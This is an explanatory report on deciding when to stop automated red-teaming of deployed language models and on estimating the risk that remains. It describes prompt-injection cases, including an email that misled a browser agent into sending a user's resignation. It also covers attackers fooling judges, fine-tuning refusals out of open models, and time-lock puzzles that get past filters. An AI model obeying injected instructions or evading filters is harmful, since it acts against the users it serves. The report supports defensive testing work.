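# When to Stop Automated Red-Teaming of a Deployed AI Model, and What Can Then Be Guaranteed

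## The attack-and-patch loop and what stopping it claims

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses before an outsider does. Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software assistants, employ people to do this and also automate it by having one model write thousands of attacks on another. In an attack-and-patch loop, the developer repairs the weaknesses these attacks expose and then attacks again. The developer can always run more attacks, so a person has to decide when to stop, and in doing so implicitly makes a claim about how safe the system now is.

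Each round of the loop starts from one fixed version of the system:

1. The attacker, usually a language model, proposes an input.
2. The system answers or, if it can use tools, acts.
3. A judge decides whether the result counts as the forbidden behaviour. The judge may be a classifier, another language model or a person.
4. The developer patches the system, either by retraining the model on the attacks that worked or by changing something around it, such as a filter on incoming text.
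5. The developer reruns the old attacks, to check that the patch stops them and has not reopened an earlier hole.

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. Reports should state whether the rate is per attempt or per goal, because the two can differ widely. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained attackers to draw unsafe answers from GPT-4 Turbo and gave them ten tries at each goal. Their more varied attackers succeeded on 79% to 86% of attempts, but the rate was 100% when only the best try at each goal was counted. The gap can be far wider. For example, an attacker that succeeds once in ten tries at every goal scores 10% per attempt and 100% per goal.

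The same experiments showed that trained attackers tend to repeat themselves. An attacker rewarded only for success got through on 96% of attempts, but its attacks were nearly all alike, scoring 0.02 on a measure of variety. Simple prompting scored 0.24 but almost never worked. This repetition makes it harder to judge when to stop the loop. Two thousand attempts by a repetitive attacker may amount to only a few dozen different ones, and a patch against the tactic it uses most can reduce the number of successful attacks to zero without blocking other tactics.

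The judge can also make mistakes. Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker trained on the judge's verdicts may learn to fool the judge instead of breaking the system, which inflates the count of successful attacks. A judge that misses real failures is worse for a stopping decision, because it can make a round look clean when attacks succeeded. These errors are less of a problem when success is an event recorded in a log, such as an email sent to a particular address.

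### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates the two main kinds of attack by who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the restrictions on what the system may produce, for instance to obtain dangerous instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the system will read, such as a web page or an email, and the victim is often the user. NIST also uses the term "direct" prompt injection for attacks in which the user overrides the application's own instructions, but "prompt injection" alone usually means the indirect kind. Willison (2024) complained that people confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection.

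The difference matters for a loop because the two attackers have different capabilities. A jailbreaker can hold a long conversation and read every reply, while someone who sends a poisoned email may get only one attempt and never see what the assistant did with it.

Prompt injection is also unusually hard to patch permanently. A language model receives its developer's instructions and the stranger's email as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C concludes that the risk may never go away entirely, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. He is especially wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase in endless ways. A developer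 whose patches are mostly filters of this kind will see old attacks fail on every rerun but learn little about whether new ones would work.

### Loops in training and loops on a live product

Some loops run while the model is still in training. In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) updated an attacking model and a target model in turn, using small models that were already old. By the end, the strongest version of the attacker succeeded on 23.5% of goals against one target, Zephyr-7B, down from 74.5% before the loop began. The loop ended after three iterations because the researchers had set that number in advance. This limit is a stopping rule, a condition for halting that is fixed beforehand, but it does not depend on how much risk is left.

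A well-documented case of an attack-and-patch loop on a product already in use is OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser whose built-in agent could read pages, click and type for the user. Fortune (2025) reported that when Atlas launched in October 2025, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, cited "extensive red-teaming" and in the same post called prompt injection an unsolved problem. Two months later OpenAI had found a new class of successful attacks on the browser.

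OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a process that closely follows the five steps. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections. This attacker could test a draft in a simulator, see a full record of how the Atlas agent would reason and act, and revise the draft several times before committing to it. The record gave it an advantage over outside attackers, who do not see the agent's reasoning. In one published demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email in the inbox misled the agent into sending the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then retrained the agent against such attacks, gave the new version to all Atlas users, and strengthened safeguards outside the model.

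OpenAI published no attack success rate from before or after the update, and it did not declare the loop finished. It expects prompt injection to persist, much as scams do, and plans to keep finding and fixing vulnerabilities. That policy is reasonable, but the question of when to stop remains, because each release is in effect a stopping point for the people who rely on that version.

LayerX, an outside security firm, also attacked AI browsers and tricked several, including Atlas, into leaking login credentials (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). LayerX notified the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026, and OpenAI has fixed the flaw (文少, 2026, *ChatGPT、Anthropic等六款AI浏览器被曝安全漏洞，用户面临隐私泄露风险*). Because the finding may predate the December update, it is not evidence against that update. OpenAI later set 9 August 2026 as the closing date for Atlas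 and moved its browsing features into a ChatGPT desktop app (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*). Test results for Atlas do not automatically apply to the app.

### The loop as a game

The attack-and-patch loop may not end by itself, because the attacker and defender may never run out of better moves. In game theory, the study of decisions whose outcome depends on what an opponent does, a zero-sum game is one in which whatever one side gains the other loses. A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. The loop would end at an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone.

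A toy example with made-up numbers shows how these fit together. Suppose a developer can set a mail filter to look hard for disguised commands or for emotional pleas, but not for both at once. Attacks of the kind the filter is set to look for work 10% of the time, and attacks of the other kind work 50% of the time. If the filter always looks for commands, the attacker's best response is to plead. The developer then resets the filter, the attacker goes back to commands, and the cycle repeats forever, even though every patch works against the attacks that prompted it. The developer can end the cycle by tossing a coin to choose the setting for each email. Commands and pleas then both work 30% of the time. If the attacker also tosses a coin, the developer can't gain by favouring either setting, and the pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

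The attacker still wins 30% of the time, though. Equilibrium means that no player can do better by changing only its own strategy, and a system at equilibrium can still be very unsafe.

Real loops fit this picture loosely. In each round the attacker searches for a best response to the current version of the system, but a search that finds nothing may mean either that the defence is strong or that the searcher is weak. The contest also isn't strictly zero-sum, because a developer who blocks legitimate email loses something that no attacker gains. Guo and colleagues mention an earlier training method designed to end in an equilibrium, but whether such a method reaches one depends on formal conditions that an ordinary loop does not check.

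### Three claims that a clean round might support

After a round without a single success, a developer could mean any of three things by calling the system finished.

*This attacker found nothing* is a claim about the past. It is true if the log is complete and the judge made no mistakes, but we can't infer from it what a future attacker, or even the same attacker on a longer run, would find.

The developer's claim that *attackers of this class rarely succeed* is a prediction. It has no definite meaning until someone states the attacker bound, meaning the limits on what an attacker controls, sees, spends and can do. The attacker class is all attackers within those limits, and the residual risk is the chance that one of them still succeeds after the last patch. To infer a low residual risk from a clean round, the developer needs a reason to think that the attempts in that round resemble what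 the rest of the class would try.

A model's resistance to one set of attacks can be a poor guide to its resistance to another. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people sent emails to a simulated assistant, trying to make it send a message its user had not asked for. The organisers later replayed contest entries against other models, including Meta SecAlign, which was trained to resist prompt injection. On older test sets, which consist mostly of attacks built from templates, fewer than 5% of attacks on Meta SecAlign had succeeded. The contest entries succeeded on 32% of attempts. Contestants had written those entries to beat other models and defences, so the 32% figure does not estimate how often a random hostile email would succeed.

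The word "rarely" also needs a number. Of the 208,095 distinct prompts the contest produced, only roughly 1.4% both triggered the forbidden action and got past the defences, but that was still about 3,000 working attacks.

One counterexample refutes the claim that *no input succeeds*, and no amount of sampling can establish it. A hundred-word email drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words can take about 10^470 forms. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but a language model may still react to them. Establishing the claim requires a certificate, a proved bound on failure that holds if its listed assumptions hold. OpenAI is cautious about the general case, writing that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". Certificates are more promising for narrower sets of inputs.

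### Stopping too early and patching too long

A developer who stops red-teaming too early releases a system with more residual risk than anyone believes. NIST gives the standard reasons: evaluations may understate what people with more time, resources or luck could do, and they describe risk at one moment, so they become outdated when someone invents a new attack.

Continued patching adds to the computing bill and can also make a system less helpful, because a system can become safer by refusing more requests. Guo and colleagues compared their method with two earlier training loops on the model Llama-2-7B. Under one of them, HARM, the second iteration lowered attack success by 2.5 percentage points, from 43.5% to 41% of goals, while the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by 3.4 points. Over all three iterations, the helpfulness score fell from 71.4 to 64.1.

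The trade-off is not inevitable. The researchers' own method cut attack success on the same model from 50.5% to 24% and lowered helpfulness by about one point. Their evidence on wrongful refusals is mixed. These became rarer on one test but increased by 5.62% in a separate comparison.

Filters have the same problem in another form. For the email contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues calibrated their detectors to keep false alarms below 5%, which is strict for a research project. At that ceiling, the assistant could reject five of every hundred honest emails someone receives in a day, which few offices would tolerate for long.

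So "keep going until nothing gets through" is not a safe default. Users notice over-blocking within days and complain, but a hole left by stopping early may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

### An invented case

This example is invented, with figures chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A company's AI assistant reads and answers staff email and must not leak private data. The attacker controls only one incoming email. In each round, an automated attacker makes 2,000 attempts, and the company patches the assistant after each of the first four rounds.

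| Round | Attempts | Successes | Attack success rate per attempt | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 240 | 12% | patch |
| 2 | 2,000 | 60 | 3% | patch |
| 3 | 2,000 | 16 | 0.8% | patch |
| 4 | 2,000 | 4 | 0.2% | patch |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0 | 0% | stop? |

Only the last 2,000 of the 10,000 attempts bear directly on the version of the assistant that staff would use. The first 8,000 tested earlier versions that no longer exist. The team could truthfully report 10,000 attempts with none succeeding in the latest round, but that would overstate how much the current version has been tested. Each of the first three patches cut the number of successes to about a quarter of what it had been in the round before. If the fourth had done the same, round five would have produced about one success, and it produced none.

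## Setting the attacker bound before testing starts

All 2,000 attempts against the company's email assistant have failed, but they came from one automated attacker that writes a single incoming email. Before the company can call the assistant safe, it has to decide which other attackers that claim covers. It should have set this attacker bound before the first round, because a team that waits for the results will be tempted to fit the bound to whatever the loop happened to try. The claim would then cover only the attempts already made, not a class of attackers.

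### Why a claim needs a bound

Theory gives little hope of showing that a model is safe against every possible attacker, although that would be a simpler claim. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any bad behaviour that training has made rare but not removed.

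The proof treats a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one ill behaved. Let w be the weight of the ill-behaved source before anyone has typed anything. Safety training can make w tiny. But suppose an attacker writes sentences that are far more typical of the ill-behaved source. Each one shifts the model's predictions towards that source, multiplying the odds in its favour by roughly e^d, where d measures how well one sentence tells the two sources apart. After n sentences the odds have grown from about w to about w × e^(dn), and some n is large enough to overwhelm any w above zero. The length that suffices, in sentences, is

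n = (1/d) × (ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4),

where ε is the gap that may remain between the model's behaviour and that of the ill-behaved source.

The formula depends on w only through its logarithm, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds just about 7/d sentences. In experiments with Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/w) at 18 to 30 and d at 5 to 20. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives two to seven sentences, even though ln(1/w) = 18 means a starting weight of about one in 66 million. These estimates are rough because nobody can extract the two sources from a real model, so the researchers used specially trained models as stand-ins.

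The theorem also assumes that the ill-behaved source stays bad and distinguishable whatever text comes before it. It does not apply if training has removed the behaviour. The length it gives is enough for an attack to succeed, but shorter attacks may also work, so a cap on message size makes attacks harder in theory but does not guarantee safety. Other limits on the attacker also matter. In a conversation, for example, the model's refusals shift the odds back towards good behaviour, so the attacker has to write more in total.

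Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) identify a different obstacle for filters in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a long, fixed amount of computing to open. The model in the proof opens these puzzles and obeys the instructions inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot tell a prompt containing a harmful puzzle from an innocent one. Limiting the attacker's computing power would not help, because the attack works through the gap in computing between the filter and the model, and the attacker needs hardly more computing than an ordinary user does.

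This result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter has no access to the model's internals, and that innocent prompts vary enough to hide a message among them. Ball and colleagues also prove a version for filters on the model's answers. It holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model, but only where harm is hard to recognise.

They admit that the model in their main proof may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real thefts. Still, their conclusion that external filters cannot ensure safety goes further than the theorem, which only rules out a proof that a filter that uses little compute protects every possible model. It leaves open whether a particular filter protects a particular email assistant.

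Both proofs assume the attacker can write enough text to carry out the construction. If outsiders could send the assistant only a date and a room number, neither construction would fit in the input. Restricting the attacker's input in this way can make a strong claim possible again.

### Seven limits to write down

The table shows a possible bound for the email assistant and what happens when the company loosens each part. Both the company and the bound are invented.

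| Limit | Bound for the assistant | Looser bound | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Text of one email per try | Attachments and calendar invitations too | The rounds hold no evidence about the new channels |
| Access | Outside view only | A copy of the model's weights | The attacker can search in private, where no rate limit applies |
| Feedback | None | Sees the assistant's replies | Later tries can improve on earlier ones, so a rate from blind tries may be too low |
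| Tries | 100 | 1,000 | The stated risk has to cover 1,000 chances |
| Computing power | One server for a day | A large cluster for a month | The attacker may find inputs too rare for the loop's own search |
| Skill | A model like the loop's attacker | A stronger model, or an expert using one | Success rates from the loop may be far too low |
| Time | Three months | Two years | The class takes in models and methods that do not exist yet |

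Access to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, changes the claim most. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) needed attacking models that would not refuse, so they fine-tuned the refusals out of 22 models with downloadable weights while preserving their general abilities. Someone who can do that to a model doesn't need to trick it, so a record of failed prompts against the original is irrelevant. Attackers who leave the model unchanged also benefit from access to the weights, because algorithms that use them usually do better than methods that imitate a human typing prompts.

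Feedback can make up for having fewer tries. In the same experiments, a judge graded the target's answers and ranked the attacker's prompts. A better judge made almost no difference when all 25 prompts counted, but it raised the success rate when only the top-ranked prompt counted. An outsider with a similar assistant could practise many emails on it and send only the best one, so a limit of one try means little unless the bound also covers private practice.

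Panfilov and colleagues review earlier findings that attacks succeed more often when attackers use more computing to generate them, and less often when the target model uses more computing to reason before it answers. A company that shortens its assistant's reasoning after testing to save money has therefore changed the system it tested.

### From one try to many

The number of tries is the easiest limit to put into a formula. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

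1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 2,000 attempts all fail, the attacker's success rate p could still be as high as about 0.15%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is 14% over 100 tries and 78% over 1,000. A company that raised its bound from 100 emails to 1,000 would therefore go from a moderate risk of a breach to a probable breach, even though the assistant and the test results had not changed.

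The company can also start from the risk it will accept and calculate how many test attempts it needs. To keep the risk over 1,000 tries to 5%, p must be no higher than about 0.0051%. Showing that at 95% confidence takes about 58,400 attempts without a success, or about 29 rounds the size of round five, all against the same version of the assistant.

Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts, and one who keeps sending near-copies of the same email may do worse. Repeated attempts can still help the attacker, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that a model can refuse a request on one run and give a harmful answer to the identical request on a later run.

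The judge's mistakes also add up over repeated tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* repeated unchanged requests and found a 100% success rate when every answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. The rate was 50% when a language model graded the content of the answers, and 42% of goals in an informal check by hand. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 200 would almost certainly report at least one break in 1,000 tries.

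A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of tries behind it. The usual score counts a success on the first query the same as a success on the last query allowed. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes discounting each success by the number of extra steps it took. For a stopping decision, a list of success rates at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tries would be more useful, because the company could look up the rate for the number of tries in its attacker bound.

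### When some goals are weaker than others

The formula uses a single p, but attack goals differ in difficulty. Suppose there are 100 kinds of private data an attacker might want from the email assistant, and the average success rate is again 0.15% per try. If all 100 are equally hard to get, an attacker who makes 1,000 tries for one particular kind succeeds 78% of the time. Now suppose one kind leaks on 15% of tries and the other 99 never leak. The average is still 0.15%, but an attacker whose target is picked at random succeeds only 1% of the time, because only one of the 100 targets can be obtained at all.

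Publishing the 1% without its bound would be dangerous. An attacker who will accept any private data, and spreads 1,000 tries at random over all 100 kinds, again has a 78% chance of success. One who finds the weak spot and keeps attacking it needs only 20 tries for a 96% chance. So the bound has to specify whether the attacker chooses the goal, and the company needs success rates for each goal as well as the average.

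Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built this variation into a forecasting method called SABER. It gives every goal its own success rate and assumes that the rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. Averaging (1 − p)^N over that curve gives the share of goals still unbroken after N tries. For large N this share is close to

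C × N^(−a),

where C is a constant that depends on a and b. If many goals have success rates near zero, a is small and extra tries pay off slowly.

To forecast the success rate after N tries per goal, a tester tries each goal n times, fits a and b to the counts of successes, and multiplies the share of goals still unbroken by (n/N)^a. Feng and colleagues fitted a = 0.37 for an attack on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini that randomly changes a prompt's spelling and capitals. With that value, ten times as many tries would leave 43% of the unbroken goals unbroken. If 75% of goals had been broken after 100 tries, the forecast for 1,000 would be about 89%.

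For another attack, which used a specially trained model, they fitted a = 0.16. That attack did better on the first try, but the random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A developer who ranks attacks by single-try success could therefore defend against the wrong one first.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, with three attackers, two target models and two judges. They ran 10,000 tries per request to establish the true rates, then forecast success over 1,000 tries from samples of 100. The forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The simpler method of plugging each request's observed success rate into the k-try formula was off by 12.04 points, largely because it treats a request with no successes in 100 tries as unbreakable.

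SABER still makes errors, and it underestimates risk more often than it overestimates it. In the worst case, it forecast 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. The Beta curve passed a test of fit in only nine of the twelve combinations, although the forecasts were still fairly accurate in the other three.

Another problem with a plain Beta curve is that it gives every goal a rate above zero, so every goal eventually breaks given enough tries. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a share of unbreakable goals. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) had to do this when it later applied the model to its own data. Some goals in that data broke on nearly every try, others broke only rarely, and many never broke in 100 tries. Whether the tester includes a share of unbreakable goals matters a great deal, because a goal that never broke in 100 tries could be unbreakable or could break once in 5,000.

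SABER works best in the middle of a loop, while some attacks still succeed. After a round with no successful attacks, the best-fitting curve gives every goal a success rate of zero and so predicts no risk at any number of tries. A patch also changes the success rates, so values of a and b from round three do not apply in round five.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn from tests in which nothing went wrong. For each query, they measure the chance that any one answer would show the bad behaviour. A developer can often calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to its next words. Two queries may both draw refusals even though one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure and the other has a one-in-a-billion chance.

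Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest chances, so the method forecasts how high those will go. It converts each chance p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share that exceeds a given score tends to fall along a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to much larger numbers of queries. The chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour is then

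1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

which is the k-try formula with a separate p for every query.

In their main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, the researchers forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. Forecasts of the combined risk over as many as 500,000 queries, based on test sets of 1,000, were typically off by a factor of about 20.

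Being off by a factor of 20 may be tolerable when the forecast is one in a billion, but not when it is one in a hundred. The main experiment also tracked the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other wordings. A smaller test counted any answer that contained a telltale keyword, which required sampling each query 100 to 500 times. An assistant that takes many steps before it leaks anything would probably need the sampling approach.

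SABER extrapolates to more tries at the same goals, while Jones and colleagues extrapolate to more queries from the same source. Neither method covers an attacker who changes tactics. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated adversaries do not adapt and that their test queries come from the same distribution as the later ones.

### A certificate for one query at a time

Unlike a forecast, a certificate holds whenever its assumptions do. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) offers a certificate for filters in which a general-purpose language model reads each input and blocks or allows it. Its method, CRISP, repeatedly rewrites the filter's instructions to try to let more legitimate inputs through while keeping the share of missed attacks below a target.

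A search that repeatedly tests instructions on the same examples will end up tailored to them. CRISP therefore sets aside labelled attacks and gives the search only restricted, rounded results from them. The final instructions then miss no more than the target share of attacks from the same source, at a confidence level fixed in advance (90% in the experiments). CRISP found instructions it could certify in all twelve prompt-injection settings, and the miss rate on fresh test data stayed below the target every time. With strict targets, though, the filter blocked many legitimate inputs. On one set of injected emails and documents, with GPT-4o-mini as the filter and a target of 10%, it missed 2% of attacks but let through only 58% of legitimate inputs.

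The certificate covers single queries. Jawad and colleagues state that it does not extend to repeated ones, to attackers who adapt, or to a change in the mix of attacks. By the k-try formula, if each query had an independent 10% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker would have a 65% chance of getting at least one of ten queries through.

The researchers ran a separate test in which attackers could send up to 100 queries per example. The filter certified at 10% let at least one query through in no more than 7% of cases, while filters tuned by two ordinary methods reached 80%. If the certified filter had missed each query independently with a 2% probability, it would have let at least one through in 87% of cases, so its misses must have been concentrated in a few attacks. This result is encouraging, but the test used only one method of varying the queries, and the certificate adds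 no guarantee to it. An attack that gets past the filter may also still fail, because the assistant may refuse it.

### Attackers more capable than the loop's own

An attacker's skill is harder to measure than its number of tries. Panfilov and colleagues used a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, as a stand-in for skill. They tested more than 600 pairings of attacking and target models on 50 harmful requests, using four attack methods and up to 25 tries per request. For each pairing, they kept the best method.

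The success rate depended mainly on the gap between the two models' scores. To measure the gap, the researchers converted each score s to ln(s/(1 − s)) and subtracted the target's value from the attacker's. Plotted against this gap, the success rate follows an S-shaped curve. Their median fit is

success rate per goal = 1 / (1 + e^(0.79 − 1.73 × gap)).

By this formula, an attacker exactly as capable as its target succeeds on 31% of goals. An attacker scoring 62% succeeds on 7% of goals against a target scoring 82%, and if the two swap roles, the attacker succeeds on 73%. A loop whose attacker is weaker than the assistant may therefore produce clean rounds that are weak evidence of how a stronger attacker would perform.

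The curve is a rough guide. Four early Llama models resisted attack far better than their scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to unusually heavy safety training, so a developer can move a system off the curve. A general test score may also understate the ability of an attacker trained specifically to break other models, although such attackers have often performed poorly against newer targets. The attackers in the study are now old, and the best scored about 62%, so the pattern is more useful than the exact percentages.

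This pattern affects how long a bound stays valid. Panfilov and colleagues forecast that people attacking by hand, whose skill stays roughly fixed, will succeed less often as models improve. But people who attack using a model become better attackers as soon as they download a better one, and the researchers advise retesting deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open model comes out. The company's three-month limit should therefore end early if such a model appears in week two.

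## Estimating the remaining risk from attack counts

Once the attacker bound is fixed, the company can use its attack counts to estimate the remaining risk, at least from the automated attacker that produced them. This estimate is easy to get wrong because the company uses the same counts to decide when to stop testing and to report how safe the assistant is.

### What a clean round rules out

If each email succeeds with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others, all 2,000 emails in round five fail with probability (1 − p)^2,000. To find the highest rate that a clean round leaves plausible, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

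p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2,000) ≈ 0.15%.

If the true rate were above the 95% upper limit, a clean round of this length would happen less than 5% of the time. The limit doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this assistant is safe, and it isn't an estimate of the rate, which could be zero. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives almost the same limit, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. This shortcut is called the rule of three.

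A round with some successful attacks can still support a limit. The four successes in round four put the 95% limit for that version at about 0.46%, and one success in about 3,170 attempts would support the same 0.15% limit as none in 2,000. A company that requires zero successes may be discarding good evidence, and it gives its testers a reason to argue that a single success didn't count.

A false independence assumption can cause a larger error. If the 2,000 emails are really 40 different attacks, each sent in 50 trivially different wordings that succeed or fail together, the company has only 40 independent results, and the limit rises from 0.15% to 7.2%.

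### Why the first clean round misleads

The 5% error rate applies to a single round that the company chose in advance to judge. A loop has many rounds, and a natural rule is to stop at the first clean one.

Suppose the company runs rounds of 500 attempts and patches after each round that contains a success. Suppose also that its patches are useless, so the true rate stays at 0.6%. A round will then produce three successes on average, but it will be clean with probability 0.994^500, or 4.9%. Every patch gives the company another chance at a lucky round. Over ten rounds, the chance of at least one clean round is

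1 − (1 − 0.049)^10 ≈ 40%,

and over twenty rounds it is 64%. When the lucky round arrives, the company will report with "95% confidence" that the rate is below 0.6%. It had a 40% chance of making that report within ten rounds about an assistant that never improved.

Longer rounds make a misleading stop less likely when the true rate is 0.6%, but the same problem occurs at lower rates. With 2,000 attempts per round and a true rate of 0.15%, each round again has a 5% chance of being clean, so ten rounds give a 40% chance of a misleading stop.

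Checking the results repeatedly within a round causes the same problem. An ordinary p-value is the probability of results at least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis being tested were true. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tester who checks the p-value continuously and stops once it looks significant is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

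### Counting kinds of attack

A count alone also doesn't show what the successful attacks have in common. Sixteen successes with one trick suggest a different patch, and a different amount of remaining work, than sixteen successes with sixteen different tricks.

Software testers have worked on this problem for years. Fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it fail, can also go on forever. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a company whose fuzzer was part of the security certification of medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk could remain. Individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

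To replace experience with an estimate, Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed methods from ecology. An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest will miss some species, and the species that turn up only once or twice hold most of the information about how many are missing. The central tool is the Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed during the Second World War while breaking Enigma codes. It estimates the chance that the next observation belongs to a kind nobody has seen yet as

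f₁ / n,

where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

If we set aside one of the n observations at random, the chance that its kind appears nowhere among the others is f₁/n, because that happens only if its kind was seen exactly once. The next observation will be compared with n others rather than n − 1, so its chance of being a new kind is about the same.

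Suppose the 16 successes in round three of the email loop fall into nine kinds of attack. Five kinds appeared once, two appeared twice, and the other two account for the remaining seven successes. The next attempt then has an estimated chance of 5/2,000, or 0.25%, of succeeding by a new kind of attack. A related formula called Chao1 estimates the number of unseen kinds from f₁ and from f₂, the number of kinds seen exactly twice:

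f₁² / (2f₂) = 25/4 ≈ 6.

So the team has probably found about nine of fifteen kinds. Böhme also gives formulas for how these figures would change with more testing. Another 2,000 attempts against the same version should find three or four of the missing kinds and reduce the chance of a new kind on the next attempt from 0.25% to about 0.11%. That would be a good reason to keep attacking before patching, since the developer could then repair twelve or thirteen kinds at once.

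The Good-Turing figure also gives the success rate to expect after a narrow patch. If the third patch blocked the nine known kinds of attack and changed nothing else, the next 2,000 attempts should produce about five successes, all of new kinds. Round four produced four successes. If all four were new kinds, the developer should suspect that its patches block particular attacks without fixing whatever makes the assistant vulnerable.

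These estimates are rough because they depend on very few events. The usual approximation for the standard error of the Good-Turing estimate is √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, which here is 0.15 percentage points, so a 95% interval around 0.25% runs from zero to about 0.54%.

### What fuzzing campaigns add

Fuzzers run far more tests than red-teaming loops do, so their estimates can be much more precise. In *STADS*, Böhme ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that browsers use to read images. He counted the paths that inputs took through the program's code.

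| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of reachable paths found | 78% | 98% |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |

The time since the last discovery changes by up to a factor of 10,000 within seconds, while the Good-Turing estimate falls steadily. A tester relying on that time would have been more inclined to stop after 12 hours than after 24, even though the search was much closer to exhausted at 24 hours. Six more days of fuzzing raised the estimated share of paths found only to 99.7%.

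Böhme classified every input by the path it took through the program, because the fuzzer never caused a crash and there were no failures to classify. Any crash would be a new kind of behaviour, so the chance of seeing new behaviour is an upper bound on the chance of seeing a crash.

The same approach would work for round five of the email loop, where counting successful attacks gives f₁ = 0 and a useless risk estimate of zero. The team could instead sort all 2,000 attempts by what the assistant did, such as which tools it called and which files it opened. If 30 patterns of behaviour appeared only once, the estimated chance of seeing a new pattern on the next attempt would be 1.5%. As a bound on risk, this is ten times looser than the 0.15% from the clean round. But it would show that the attacker is still provoking new behaviour, which is a reason to doubt that the search is complete.

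Engineers can test a bridge at a few loads and infer how it will behave at loads in between, because bridges behave continuously. Böhme quotes the computer scientist John Rushby, who argued in 1992 that software tests reveal little about untested cases because software lacks this continuity. One can also easily write a program with a fatal branch that random inputs will almost never reach. Böhme replies to these objections that the estimators don't need continuity and that typical programs don't look like such counterexamples.

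His reply works better for accidents than for attacks. The estimators predict how often one particular source of inputs will produce something new, not what somebody else could find on purpose. An expert's first attempt may be an input that the fuzzer would generate once in a trillion tries. Böhme accepts this limit, writing that the estimates hold only within the fuzzer's search space and only for failures the checking tool can recognise.

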